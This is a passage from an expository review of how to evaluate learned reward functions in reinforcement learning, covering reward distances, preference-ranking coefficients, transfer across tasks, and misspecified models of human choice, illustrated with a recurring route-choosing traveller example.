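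In large environments, engineers have to estimate STARC distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, where the distance runs from 0 to 2. A shaped version of the true reward should have been at 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with an additional target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This is the order they expected, so the estimates can rank candidate rewards. But the estimates can't support a guarantee, because an engineer who sees 0.90 can't tell that the real distance is 0.

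In *STARC*, a post summarising the paper, Skalse (2025) says a main reason for developing the metrics was to study errors in inferred rewards.

### When nobody knows the true reward

All these distances need a reference reward, but an engineer who already had the person's true reward would not need to learn one. Gleave and colleagues reply that the true reward is available in benchmarks, where researchers compare learning methods. When evaluating it takes a lot of resources, they suggest using a substitute learned from a large dataset as the reference. If the substitute is within ε of the truth, a learned reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the substitute plus ε. Without any reference, engineers could at least look for groups of similar rewards learned by different methods, on the grounds that agreement makes an answer more likely to be right.

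These replies help less outside benchmarks. Nobody can check ε without access to the true reward, and methods trained on the same misleading answers may all make the same mistake, such as omitting the toll on route A.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's ranking of behaviour as the reference instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function reproduces that ranking. Let P be the number of pairs of trajectories that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only for the person. The coefficient is

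(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In one of the paper's examples, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so it has a higher expected reward than staying parked, but most people would stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Potential shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

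Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for a small simulated world in which an agent must find food and water. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and tried to pick the reward function that matched it better. With only the reward functions to compare, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95% with an added chart of the rankings. Their reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficients and 1.83 with the added chart. They also finished faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

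The ranking in the study came from the task's own scoring rule, which stood in for a human expert, so it contained none of the errors a person would make. The study also didn't count the time needed to produce a ranking. The coefficient doesn't bound regret, because it counts disagreements without considering how much regret each one causes. For the balanced traveller, an estimated weight of 0.35 on minutes ranks the routes B, C, A, and the fast preference ranks them A, B, C. Each gets one pair wrong and has a coefficient of 0.33, but the first leads to her best route and the second to a regret of 0.5.

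### Guarantees too loose to use

Critics can also object that the guarantees are too weak to be informative at the distances that occur in practice. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, as in the random tests, a coverage distribution that treats all conceivable steps as equally likely may need a K of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096. Even if every reward has the same magnitude, EPIC's limit on regret is then lower than the largest conceivable regret only for distances below about 0.00003. The best learned reward in PointMaze had a distance of 0.026 or more. A coverage distribution closer to what the optimal policies do gives a smaller K, but finding one requires a good idea of those policies, which the method was meant to avoid needing. For STARC, the theorems prove that U and L exist but don't give values that work in every environment, so an engineer must work them out for each one.

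Adding bad options can also make a distance misleadingly small. Suppose the map includes the route of 60 minutes and 30 points from the earlier example. All three travellers rank it last by a wide margin, so their costs become strongly correlated, and the Pearson distance between fast and calm drops from 0.96 to 0.12. The regrets between them stay the same.

Defenders of STARC would answer that these regrets really have become small as a share of the range. That is a good answer if training might produce a policy that takes the 60-minute route, since both travellers need to avoid that route and so have a lot in common. If every planner avoids it anyway, the engineer should leave it out of the comparison.

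Although the constants are loose, the bound on regret still shrinks to zero with the distance, which is enough to prove that a learning method's regret will approach zero given sufficient data. Completeness also guarantees that a large STARC distance means a large worst-case regret, because some pair of policies has regret in proportion to the distance. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

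## Whether a good score in one environment carries over to another

A robot usually learns its owner's preference on a few tasks and then works on many others, so an engineer needs to know what a good score on the first tasks predicts about the rest. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted accurate weights because they expected the available policies to change. Those who judge by behaviour reply that an engineer can measure regret on several tasks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, compared regret with weight alignment and found weaknesses in both. Regret applies only to a single task, and alignment ignores the planner that turns weights into movements.

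### Two estimates that swap places

Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate both weaknesses with a Dubins car whose turning radius the planner can choose. The features are path length and total squared jerk, and the user weights them equally, at (0.5, 0.5). One estimate gives more weight to comfort and the other gives more weight to speed, by the same amount. The second task differs from the first only in its goal.

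| Estimate | Alignment | Regret, first task | Regret, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort-leaning (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Speed-leaning (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Alignment can't separate the two estimates, although one loses more than six times as much as the other in the first task. Regret in the first task does separate them, but it favours the estimate that does worse in the second. (The paper prints a relative reward of 0.1 for the speed-leaning estimate in the second task. This looks like a misprint for 1, because the path earns exactly the optimal reward.)

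Such reversals happen because the weights at which a planner switches from one path to another depend on the task. When the planner has to get round an obstacle, a wide range of weights may lead to the same tight detour, and only a high enough weight on length makes it switch to the other side. If the goal or the obstacle moves, an error in the weights that didn't change the path before may now change it.

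### How bad the worst cases are

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two theorems about the worst case. The first shows that the difference in reward between the best path and the learned one can be arbitrarily large at any alignment below 1. This is consistent with the earlier limit on regret, the weight error times the spread of the features, because the theorem lets the task vary and nothing limits the spread across all possible tasks.

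Suppose a planner estimates the balanced traveller's weights as (0.52, 0.48), an alignment of 0.999, and must choose between a route that takes 100 minutes longer and one that has 108 more points of discomfort. Under the estimated weights, the extra time carries a penalty of 52 and the extra discomfort 51.84, so the planner picks the uncomfortable route. Under her own weights the penalties are 50 and 54, which gives a regret of 4, just below the limit of 4.2. If both differences were ten times larger, the alignment would be the same, but the regret would be 40 and the limit 42. To guarantee a limit on the regret, an engineer therefore needs to know how far apart the routes can be as well as the alignment.

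Measuring regret as a ratio removes the dependence on the length of the trip if every feature is a cost and every weight is positive. Both estimated weights here are within 4% of the true ones, so the estimated cost of any route is within 4% of its true cost. On any map, the chosen route therefore costs at most 1.04/0.96 = 1.083 times the lowest cost. High alignment doesn't guarantee this, because a large proportional error in a small weight barely changes the alignment. If the true weights are (0.99, 0.01) and the estimate is (1, 0), the alignment is 0.99995, but the planner ignores discomfort and could accept any amount of it to save a minute.

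The second theorem concerns scores based on behaviour. Even if an estimate earns nearly all the available reward in training, the share it earns in test tasks can be arbitrarily small. Suppose all the roads in the training town are equally uncomfortable. A planner that gives discomfort no weight then correctly gets a perfect score, because discomfort doesn't affect which road is best. In the next town, it chooses a road of 9 minutes and 991 points of discomfort over one of 10 minutes and 10 points. For the balanced traveller, the chosen road has a penalty of 500 and the other a penalty of 10.

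### Results for random users and tasks

Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested the measures on ordinary problems using three simulated tasks. In Dubins, the car also has to keep away from people. Driver is the four-feature driving task from the earlier learning experiments. In Server, a robot arm serves drinks, and eight features describe its choice of drink and how it moves over a plate and a stove. They drew 100 random weight vectors at a time, picked some of them as users and treated all 100 as estimates of each user's weights. They computed the correlations separately for 1,000 combinations of user and task.

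Wilde and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020, with 40 random users in the driving tasks and 200 estimates for each. For Driver, they made five test scenes by changing the initial state of the other car. For Mobile, they changed where the robot started and finished.

| Experiment | Accuracy of weights against behaviour | Behaviour in training against behaviour in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins, 2023 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
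| Driver, 2023 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Server, 2023 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Driver, 2020 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Extended Driver, 2020 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Mobile, 2020 | none | none |

All the numbers are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The 2023 paper's numbers are means. That paper measures the accuracy of the weights by alignment and behaviour by relative reward, while the 2020 paper uses weight error and path error.

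Behaviour in training is the better predictor in most rows, but the means for 2023 average over large differences. For individual users and tasks in Driver, the correlation between alignment and reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some tasks, nearly every estimate with an alignment above 0.5 was close to optimal, while in others an estimate with an alignment of about 0.95 could yield less than a quarter of the reward on the paper's normalised scale. In two of the five driving scenes that the paper plots, almost any weights produced good driving for four of the five users, so low regret in those cases is not evidence that the robot has learned anything.

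The papers differ most on Driver, where the correlation between training and testing is 0.92 in the 2020 paper and 0.48 in the 2023 paper. Both use the same kinds of features, so the difference probably comes from the tests. The 2020 scenes varied only the other car, and the paper gives a single correlation for the whole experiment. If some users are hard to satisfy in every scene, pooling all users raises the correlation, even when the training score is a poor guide for any one of them. The 2023 paper also reports a mean rank correlation, which compares only the order of the estimates, of 0.76 for Driver. A training score may be a fair way to choose between two estimates even when it can't predict how much either will lose. This doesn't hold for Dubins, where the rank correlation was 0.45.

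These correlations are for random estimates, whereas a learning method should produce estimates closer to the truth. Wilde and colleagues found that weight errors up to 0.01 caused no loss in any test scene in the Driver environment. An error of 0.01 corresponds to an alignment of 0.98, but in the Dubins example one estimate with the same alignment had a regret of 0.52. How accurate the weights need to be therefore depends on the problem.

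### Features that recur and features that don't

Wilde and colleagues explain the failure in Mobile by distinguishing global from local features. Speed and lane position are global because they matter in every driving scene. The marked areas in Mobile are local because the weight on each one matters only when the robot might pass through it. A perfect trip across the north side of a building is therefore no evidence that the weight on an area beside the south door is right. The total weight error is no better a guide to the next trip, because it combines errors for areas that matter on that trip with errors for areas that don't.

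Server's features concern particular objects, but the correlation between training and testing was still high, with a mean of 0.80 and a median of 0.91. A likely reason is that the plate, the stove and the choice of drinks recur across its tasks. If so, a score carries over when the new task depends on the same features as the old one, whether or not those features are tied to a place or an object.

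Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that makes this precise. An expert demonstrates the same task in several environments that differ in where the agent starts or in what its actions do. After N demonstrations, with the training environments chosen by the paper's method, the regret in a new environment is at most of the order of

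C/N + g × B²

leaving out logarithmic factors. C depends mainly on how many independent directions of the reward the training environments reveal. B is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector. The number g measures how strongly the best policy in the new environment responds to directions that no training environment revealed. More demonstrations shrink C/N but have no effect on the other term.

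Suppose a planner's features include tolls, but none of the training towns charges one. Watching more journeys in those towns will improve its estimates of how much the traveller minds travel time and discomfort, but not of how much they mind tolls. If the next town has a toll road, the planner can learn this only from a demonstration in a town with tolls or by asking the traveller.

The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features and that the expert acts optimally except for a known amount of randomness. If the expert does worse than this, the added error is only proportional to the shortfall.

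Villin and colleagues tested their method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, then measured its largest regret over 1,000 new environments. The table compares training on environments that all differ from each other to a similar degree with training on a set where some are near-duplicates and others are unusual.

| Method | Evenly varied training | Unevenly varied training |
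|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from the most informative environments | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Reward learned from each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Here, a learned reward transferred better than copied behaviour only when the demonstrations came from several environments. When they came from one environment, the reward transferred worse. Researchers often learn a reward instead of copying behaviour because they expect the reward to transfer better.

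An environment can be useful even if the expert can't solve it. In a test with 100 random mazes, the method often chose mazes whose goals the expert couldn't reach. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the reachable squares was worth more than any other. When the method chose mazes this way from the start, it reached the same regret with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

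### Inventing environments that separate the candidates

The same idea works when asking the traveller questions. On the three-route map, the balanced traveller's answers can narrow her weight on minutes only to between 0.41 and 4/7. A question about an imaginary map can narrow it further. If one route has 10 minutes and 15 points and another has 23 minutes and 3 points, the two tie at a weight of 0.48, so her choice between them shows whether her weight is above or below 0.48.

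*CRED* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) automates the search for such maps. Its program draws a varied sample of weights that fit the answers so far, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison should provide the most information. It repeats this in many imaginary environments, using a statistical model to choose which one to try next, and then uses the most informative comparison it has found as the next question.

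One experiment used walking routes over brick, gravel, sand and grass on a 15-by-15 grid, with one landscape for training and three for testing. In another, the program learned on an artificial network of 12 streets with distances between 1 and 5. The researchers then tested it on real streets within 500 metres of a central point, taken from the public map database OpenStreetMap, with distances up to 405. Ten simulated users weighted distance, travel time and changes in elevation differently. The table shows the mean regret in the test environments as a percentage of the best policy's reward.

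| Source of the questions | Grid | Streets |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Policy for the average estimate | 6.32 | 0.62 |
| Policy for the average estimate, imaginary environments | 4.77 | 3.49 |
| Best trajectories for sampled weights | 4.54 | 1.72 |
| CRED (sampled weights and imaginary environments) | 0.70 | 0.01 |

CRED's lead on the grid was statistically significant. Its standard deviation was 6.58 points, which suggests that most of the learned weights led to almost no loss and a few led to a large one. On the streets, Tung and colleagues report a 97% reduction in regret compared with the best alternative, but that alternative lost only a third of one percent, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When questions there were based on the average estimate instead of sampled weights, regret was higher with imaginary environments (3.49) than without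 them (0.62).

The experiments also assume that the robot knows all the relevant features and that the user's weights are the same in every environment. They therefore test whether a program can recover weights that transfer, but not whether people's preferences transfer.

A later version, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), replaces regret with the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of possible feature values. This score doesn't depend on a planner, so it measures how well the program has learned the preference rather than what the robot will do. CRED reached 0.998 in a lunar landing task, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for navigation.

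The 2026 paper also reports a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task for each method. The researchers told participants which behaviour to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt, so that they could compare the learned weights with known ones. For the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments. For navigation, it was 0.78 and 0.57. Only the navigation difference was statistically significant. Because the preferences were assigned, the study shows that people could answer CRED's questions consistently, but not that the method can recover preferences they already hold.

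### When only the policy is new

A learned reward can fail to carry over to a new policy even when the environment stays the same. In many systems, the policy acts, a person compares the results, the program updates the reward function, and the policy trains on the new version. Researchers usually evaluate the policy this process produces. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, instead froze the final reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch and scored that policy by the true reward.

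McKinney and colleagues first tried this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using simulated answers to 2,000 comparisons. When the original policy had more training time between comparisons, it ended up running better, but new policies trained on the reward learned alongside it ran worse. With the longest training (8 million steps), most of the comparisons involved good running, while with 1 million steps they ranged from bad to good. They suggest that the reward from the longer training was learned from too few examples of bad running to guide an untrained policy.

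In another experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policy rarely left that room, so the comparisons included little data from the outer room, and the learned reward was sometimes high there by accident. Some new policies did better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five separately trained reward networks reduced these accidental values, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

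Regret as defined for the three travellers would have detected the failure in the two rooms. It is measured on the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and the original policy wasn't optimal because it had never found the accidental rewards in the other room. Its low loss therefore didn't imply low regret. The failure in HalfCheetah may be different. If the reward is correct for good running but gives an untrained policy no useful guidance, its regret could be zero even though nobody can train a policy on it.

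Later work found fewer failures. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a faulty reward and reports the same test with new policies. These policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when a new policy trained for much longer than those used during the repair.

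A learned reward may also work well in two environments by luck. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward matched the true one in a simple game but gave very different values once the game had a second goal. Policies trained on the two rewards still scored almost the same in both versions. The paper argues that the learned reward would fail completely in a third version, where it would send the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

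### What evidence would favour each measure

Judging a learned reward by the behaviour it produces is well supported if regret in the test tasks predicts regret in use for each user, not just for a pool of users. The test tasks must also be hard enough for bad weights to fail, and the engineer should train a new policy on the learned reward instead of reusing the original policy. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing the test tasks adversarially, by searching for those where the estimate does worst. This search might bound the regret in any other task, which random tests can't do.

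An experiment would support learning accurate weights if, after the same number of questions, the method that learned them more accurately had lower regret on new maps than one that chose its questions to reduce regret on the training map. The CRED experiments come close, but none of the methods they compare chooses questions by regret. Wilde and Alonso-Mora propose a sensible compromise between the two standards, which is to keep only the sets of weights that do as well as the estimate in training, then choose the set with the best worst case in other tasks. For the traveller on route B, whose weight on minutes could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4/7, an estimate of 0.43 is off by at most 0.14, while one of 0.31 could be off by 0.26.

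A distance between reward functions would be useful if it let engineers predict, before training a new policy, which rewards will fail. The results so far are discouraging. In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 training steps, but new policies trained on those rewards did no worse. HalfCheetah, where new policies did fail, would be a better test if the coverage distribution included the clumsy movements of a policy early in training.

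## How a wrong model of the person leads to a wrong objective

Most of the experiments so far used simulated people who chose exactly as the learning program's model of them predicted. With real people, the program has to rely on a guess about how a preference turns into a choice. If that guess is wrong, more observations may not help, as in the earlier toll example.

### Three models of choice

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does. It needs a behavioural model, a rule for the policy that a person with a given reward function would follow, so that the program can work backwards from policy to reward. Researchers mostly use three:

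- Optimality: the person always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: better actions are more likely. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β × Q\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the expected total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best.
- Maximum causal entropy: the person maximises expected reward plus α times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how random those choices are.

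Suppose a traveller takes route B once. Under the optimality model, her weight on minutes must be between 0.3 and 4/7. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a weight of 0.43 makes B most likely, but even the fast traveller would take B on 17% of trips, so a single trip doesn't rule out any weight.

Suppose roadworks close C, and over many trips she takes B three-quarters of the time and A the rest. If she were a perfect optimiser, she would use both routes only if their costs were equal, which puts her weight at 4/7, or 0.57. In the Boltzmann model, the log odds of taking B over A equal β times the difference in their costs. With β = 1 this gives 4 − 7t = ln 3, so t = 0.41, and with β = 0.5 it gives t = 0.26. When C reopens, a planner using 0.41 sends her along B and one using 0.26 sends her along C.

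For a single choice like this, maximum causal entropy gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model with β = 1/α, but over several steps the two models differ. Suppose a left turn leads to one road and a right turn leads to a choice of two, and all three roads are equally good. A Boltzmann traveller turns each way half the time. With α = 1, a maximum-entropy traveller turns right two times in three, because turning right gives her another choice to randomise. An observer who watched her and assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 1 would wrongly infer that the roads on the right are better by ln 2, about 0.69.

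### Mistakes that leave the best policy intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which wrong models still lead to a usable reward function. They assume the program is given the person's exact policy. If the program uses model f while the person follows model g, it infers a reward function R' for which f(R') = g(R), where R is the person's true reward function. They then ask whether R' has the same optimal policies as R, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

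| The program assumes | Same optimal policies if | Same ranking of policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | the model is exactly right | no guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | only α is wrong |

A wrong β does no harm here because it only rescales the reward. With β = 1, the balanced traveller takes A on 35% of trips, B on 57% and C on 8%. A program that assumes β = 2 infers weights of (0.25, 0.25), which rank the routes just as (0.5, 0.5) do. The estimates of 0.41 and 0.26 above don't contradict this, because both rank B above A, the only routes open at the time, and the theorem doesn't cover routes that open later.

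The condition for keeping the optimal policies is easy to meet, but the rest of the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose the balanced traveller takes B on 60% of trips and otherwise picks A or C with equal probability. A program with the Boltzmann model correctly infers that B is best, but it also infers that A and C tie, which puts her weight on minutes at 0.41. If B closes, the planner may then pick C instead of A, as it did with the earlier estimate of 0.35. If she takes A most often out of habit, although B suits her better, the program wrongly infers that A is her best route.

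By contrast, if the discount factor or the transition model (which predicts where each action leads) is wrong, none of the three models guarantees even the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a similar ranking of policies, but they left the question for later work.

### When a small mistake leads to a small error

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, took up that question using a STARC distance, which puts an upper limit on regret. Here it runs from 0 for reward functions that rank all policies alike to 1 for those that rank them in opposite orders. They call model f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

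1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. This keeps the learned reward close to the true one.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so the program also does well when its model is right.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the program never sees behaviour that its model calls impossible.
4. f and g are different.

For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, they prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when the person behaves as f predicts for some reward function within ε of their own. For example, a traveller may slightly misjudge how much a bumpy road bothers her, as long as she otherwise chooses as the model predicts. The optimality model fails for any small enough ε, because two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

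Under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, the learned reward can have a large error even when the person's policy is close to what the model predicts. The same is true when a program estimates the policy from a limited number of trips. Skalse and Abate prove that a model can guarantee an error of at most ε, for policies that differ from its prediction by up to δ, exactly when reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. They then prove that no continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are both continuous.

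This is because people with weak preferences behave almost at random. If we shrink the fast traveller's weights to a hundredth of their size, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she takes A, B and C on 34%, 34% and 32% of trips. With the signs of those weights reversed, it predicts 32%, 33% and 35%. The two sets of weights produce almost the same behaviour even though they rank the options in opposite orders. Fixing the overall size of the reward function doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all of that size can come from potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

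### How a discount factor that is off by 0.01 can do damage

The results for the discount factor and the transition model are just as negative. Skalse and Abate show that if either is wrong by any amount, the models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. They describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions, but by their formula unrelated ones are about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. That is still twice the distance between the fast and balanced travellers.

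Suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.90, but the traveller's is 0.91. The program could take any reward function that fits her behaviour and add a bonus of 900 for driving onto a bridge and a penalty of 1,000 for driving off it one step later. At 0.90, the later penalty counts for 900 and cancels the bonus, so the new reward function fits equally well. At 0.91, the penalty counts for 910, so the two terms make crossing the bridge worth 10 points less. With the signs reversed, they make it worth 10 points more. If the discount factors were closer together, larger terms would produce the same error.

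How much this matters depends on how the learned reward is used. If the planner works in the same environment and keeps the discount factor of 0.90, the two mistakes cancel under the optimality or Boltzmann model. This is because the policy that is optimal for the learned reward at 0.90 consists of the actions the model identifies as the person's best, and these are in fact her best. Testing the program there would not reveal the error. It can appear when an engineer corrects the discount factor or when the roads change, which is when an accurate reward function is supposed to be most useful.

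A wrong transition model can similarly lead to a wrong objective. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a grid with a slippery floor, where each move is equally likely to go straight ahead or along either neighbouring diagonal. One reward function gives 1 point for any step with a rightward component. Another subtracts 1 point for a step straight to the right and gives 2 for each rightward diagonal, so an attempted move to the right also averages 1 point. If both functions reverse the signs for leftward steps, the robot behaves identically under either. On a floor that isn't slippery, it goes right under the first and left under the second.

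These theorems cover the worst case, so a model loses its guarantee if even one pair of reward functions causes trouble, even if most pairs don't. Skalse and Abate point out that a program may avoid the bad pairs by considering fewer reward functions. If it allows only weights on minutes and discomfort, for instance, it can't add 900 points for a bridge. But the true reward function must still be among those it considers, and it won't be if it depends on a feature the program leaves out.

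In practice, better behavioural models seem to help. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is harder. Skalse and Abate also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring the simplest joint explanation always leaves degenerate solutions available.

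### Choosing from options the program didn't expect

A program also has to assume which options the person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more in it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging and doesn't mind paying more for less.

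A wrong model of the person can raise or lower regret. In the table below, each traveller takes the best route she knows of. The program assumes that she knows of A, B and C, works out the range of weights that fit her choice, and plans for the midpoint. The last column gives the regret if the program had used the routes she actually knew of.

| Traveller | Routes she knows | She takes | Regret if the program assumes A, B and C | Regret if it knows her options |
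|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | A and B | B | 1.0 (picks B) | 0 (picks C) |
| Balanced | A and B | B | 0 (picks B) | 2.0 (picks C) |
| Calm | A and the 60-minute route | A | 3.6 (picks A) | 1.0 (picks B) |

For the balanced traveller, the false assumption helps. Her choice of B over A shows only that her weight on minutes is at most 4/7, and the midpoint of that range, 0.29, leads to C. The program wrongly assumes that she also rejected C, which raises the estimate to 0.44 and leads to B.

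Freedman and colleagues made the same comparison in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, where a robot had 35 steps to reach a goal and could cross lava on the way. The robot was given the reward for reaching the goal but had to infer the weights on lava and on each step. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among their options. The robot then inferred the weights twice, once with the right set of options and once with a wrong set, and the researchers measured how much true reward it lost by using the wrong set. They tested five kinds of mismatch, with six random examples of each in every grid.

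The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so most mismatches didn't change what the robot did. When the best path was in both sets, assuming too many options and assuming too few had opposite effects that cancelled out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects always cancel out in this way if the person would make the same choice from either set and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, because swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain.

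In the worst mismatch, the robot wrongly assumed that the best path was available to the person, and the person's real set of paths and the assumed set each contained paths that the other lacked. The regret could be ten times the highest regret for the kinds that differed from it in only one of these respects. The calm traveller in the last row of the table is in this position. She took the route that is worst for her of the three in the program's set, so the program infers nearly the opposite of her preference. This can't happen when the program's set includes all her real options and she had more than one, because the set then also contains options that she rejected for being worse.

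In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person demonstrated a long path through lava, and the resulting regret was 0.67, a third of the goal's value.

When a program can't know someone's options, it may be safer to assume too few. *I Know What You Meant* proves that underestimating what a person could have demonstrated gives better worst-case performance than overestimating it. If the program had assumed that the calm traveller in the last row knew only route A, it would have learned nothing from her trip and sent her along B, with a regret of 1.0 instead of 3.6.

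### Do people compare total reward or closeness to the best?

Most systems that learn from comparisons of short clips assume that people go by partial return, the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose the alternative mentioned earlier, that people go by regret. If actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

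V\*(start) − (reward in the clip + V\*(end))

where V\* is the highest total reward achievable from a state. Both models make a preference more likely as the difference between the clips grows.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because the robot in the second clip has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. In another of the paper's examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet.

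Partial return also leaves part of the reward undetermined. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of the comparisons. A program learning from them therefore can't distinguish a penalty of 1 point per step from a bonus of 1 point per step, although the bonus would give the robot a reason never to finish. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, but that answers based on partial return don't guarantee this in three settings, including tasks whose length can vary.

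Knox and colleagues then collected people's comparisons in a grid world. The regret model predicted the answers better, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that fitted people's interests better. However, the model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible when they don't know the task well. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than the luck involved, so they would rate buying a lottery ticket as a bad decision even if the ticket won. The two models make identical predictions for complete trips that have the same start and end and involve no chance, such as the three routes.

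*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people answer by regret but the program assumes they answer by partial return. The program then treats how far each step falls short of the best one as a negative reward. By the formula above, when actions have predictable results, this is the true reward plus potential shaping with V\* as the potential, so it ranks policies correctly. But the program still can't determine the constant, and if it learns a bonus per step, the robot may again avoid finishing.

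Researchers could also change how people answer instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Partial return remains appealing, according to the paper, because it makes learning simpler and so much research already relies on it. Knox and colleagues had suspected that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they use. Training would have to change how people report their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Even if it did, answers from people trained to use partial return would still not determine the constant.

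### People who are still finding out what they like

All these models treat the person's policy as fixed, but someone new to a town may try several routes before settling on one. A program that assumes near-optimal choice will count those early trips as evidence of her preference. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees such a newcomer's actions but not her rewards, and must estimate her reward function after every step.

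They first assume only that the newcomer's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so her average regret falls towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is her best option. The calm traveller who tried A, B and C in turn had a cumulative regret of 4.6. If she stays with C from then on, an observer who always recommends her previous route has a cumulative regret of 4.6 plus the regret of the first guess.

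The observer can't learn much more than this. Someone who takes the same action every time may value it above all the others, or may value all the actions equally. She has no regret in either case, so the observer can't tell from her behaviour which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating the full reward function, there is a newcomer for whom the average error never shrinks to zero. The same holds for estimates of how likely a Boltzmann chooser with her rewards would be to take each action.

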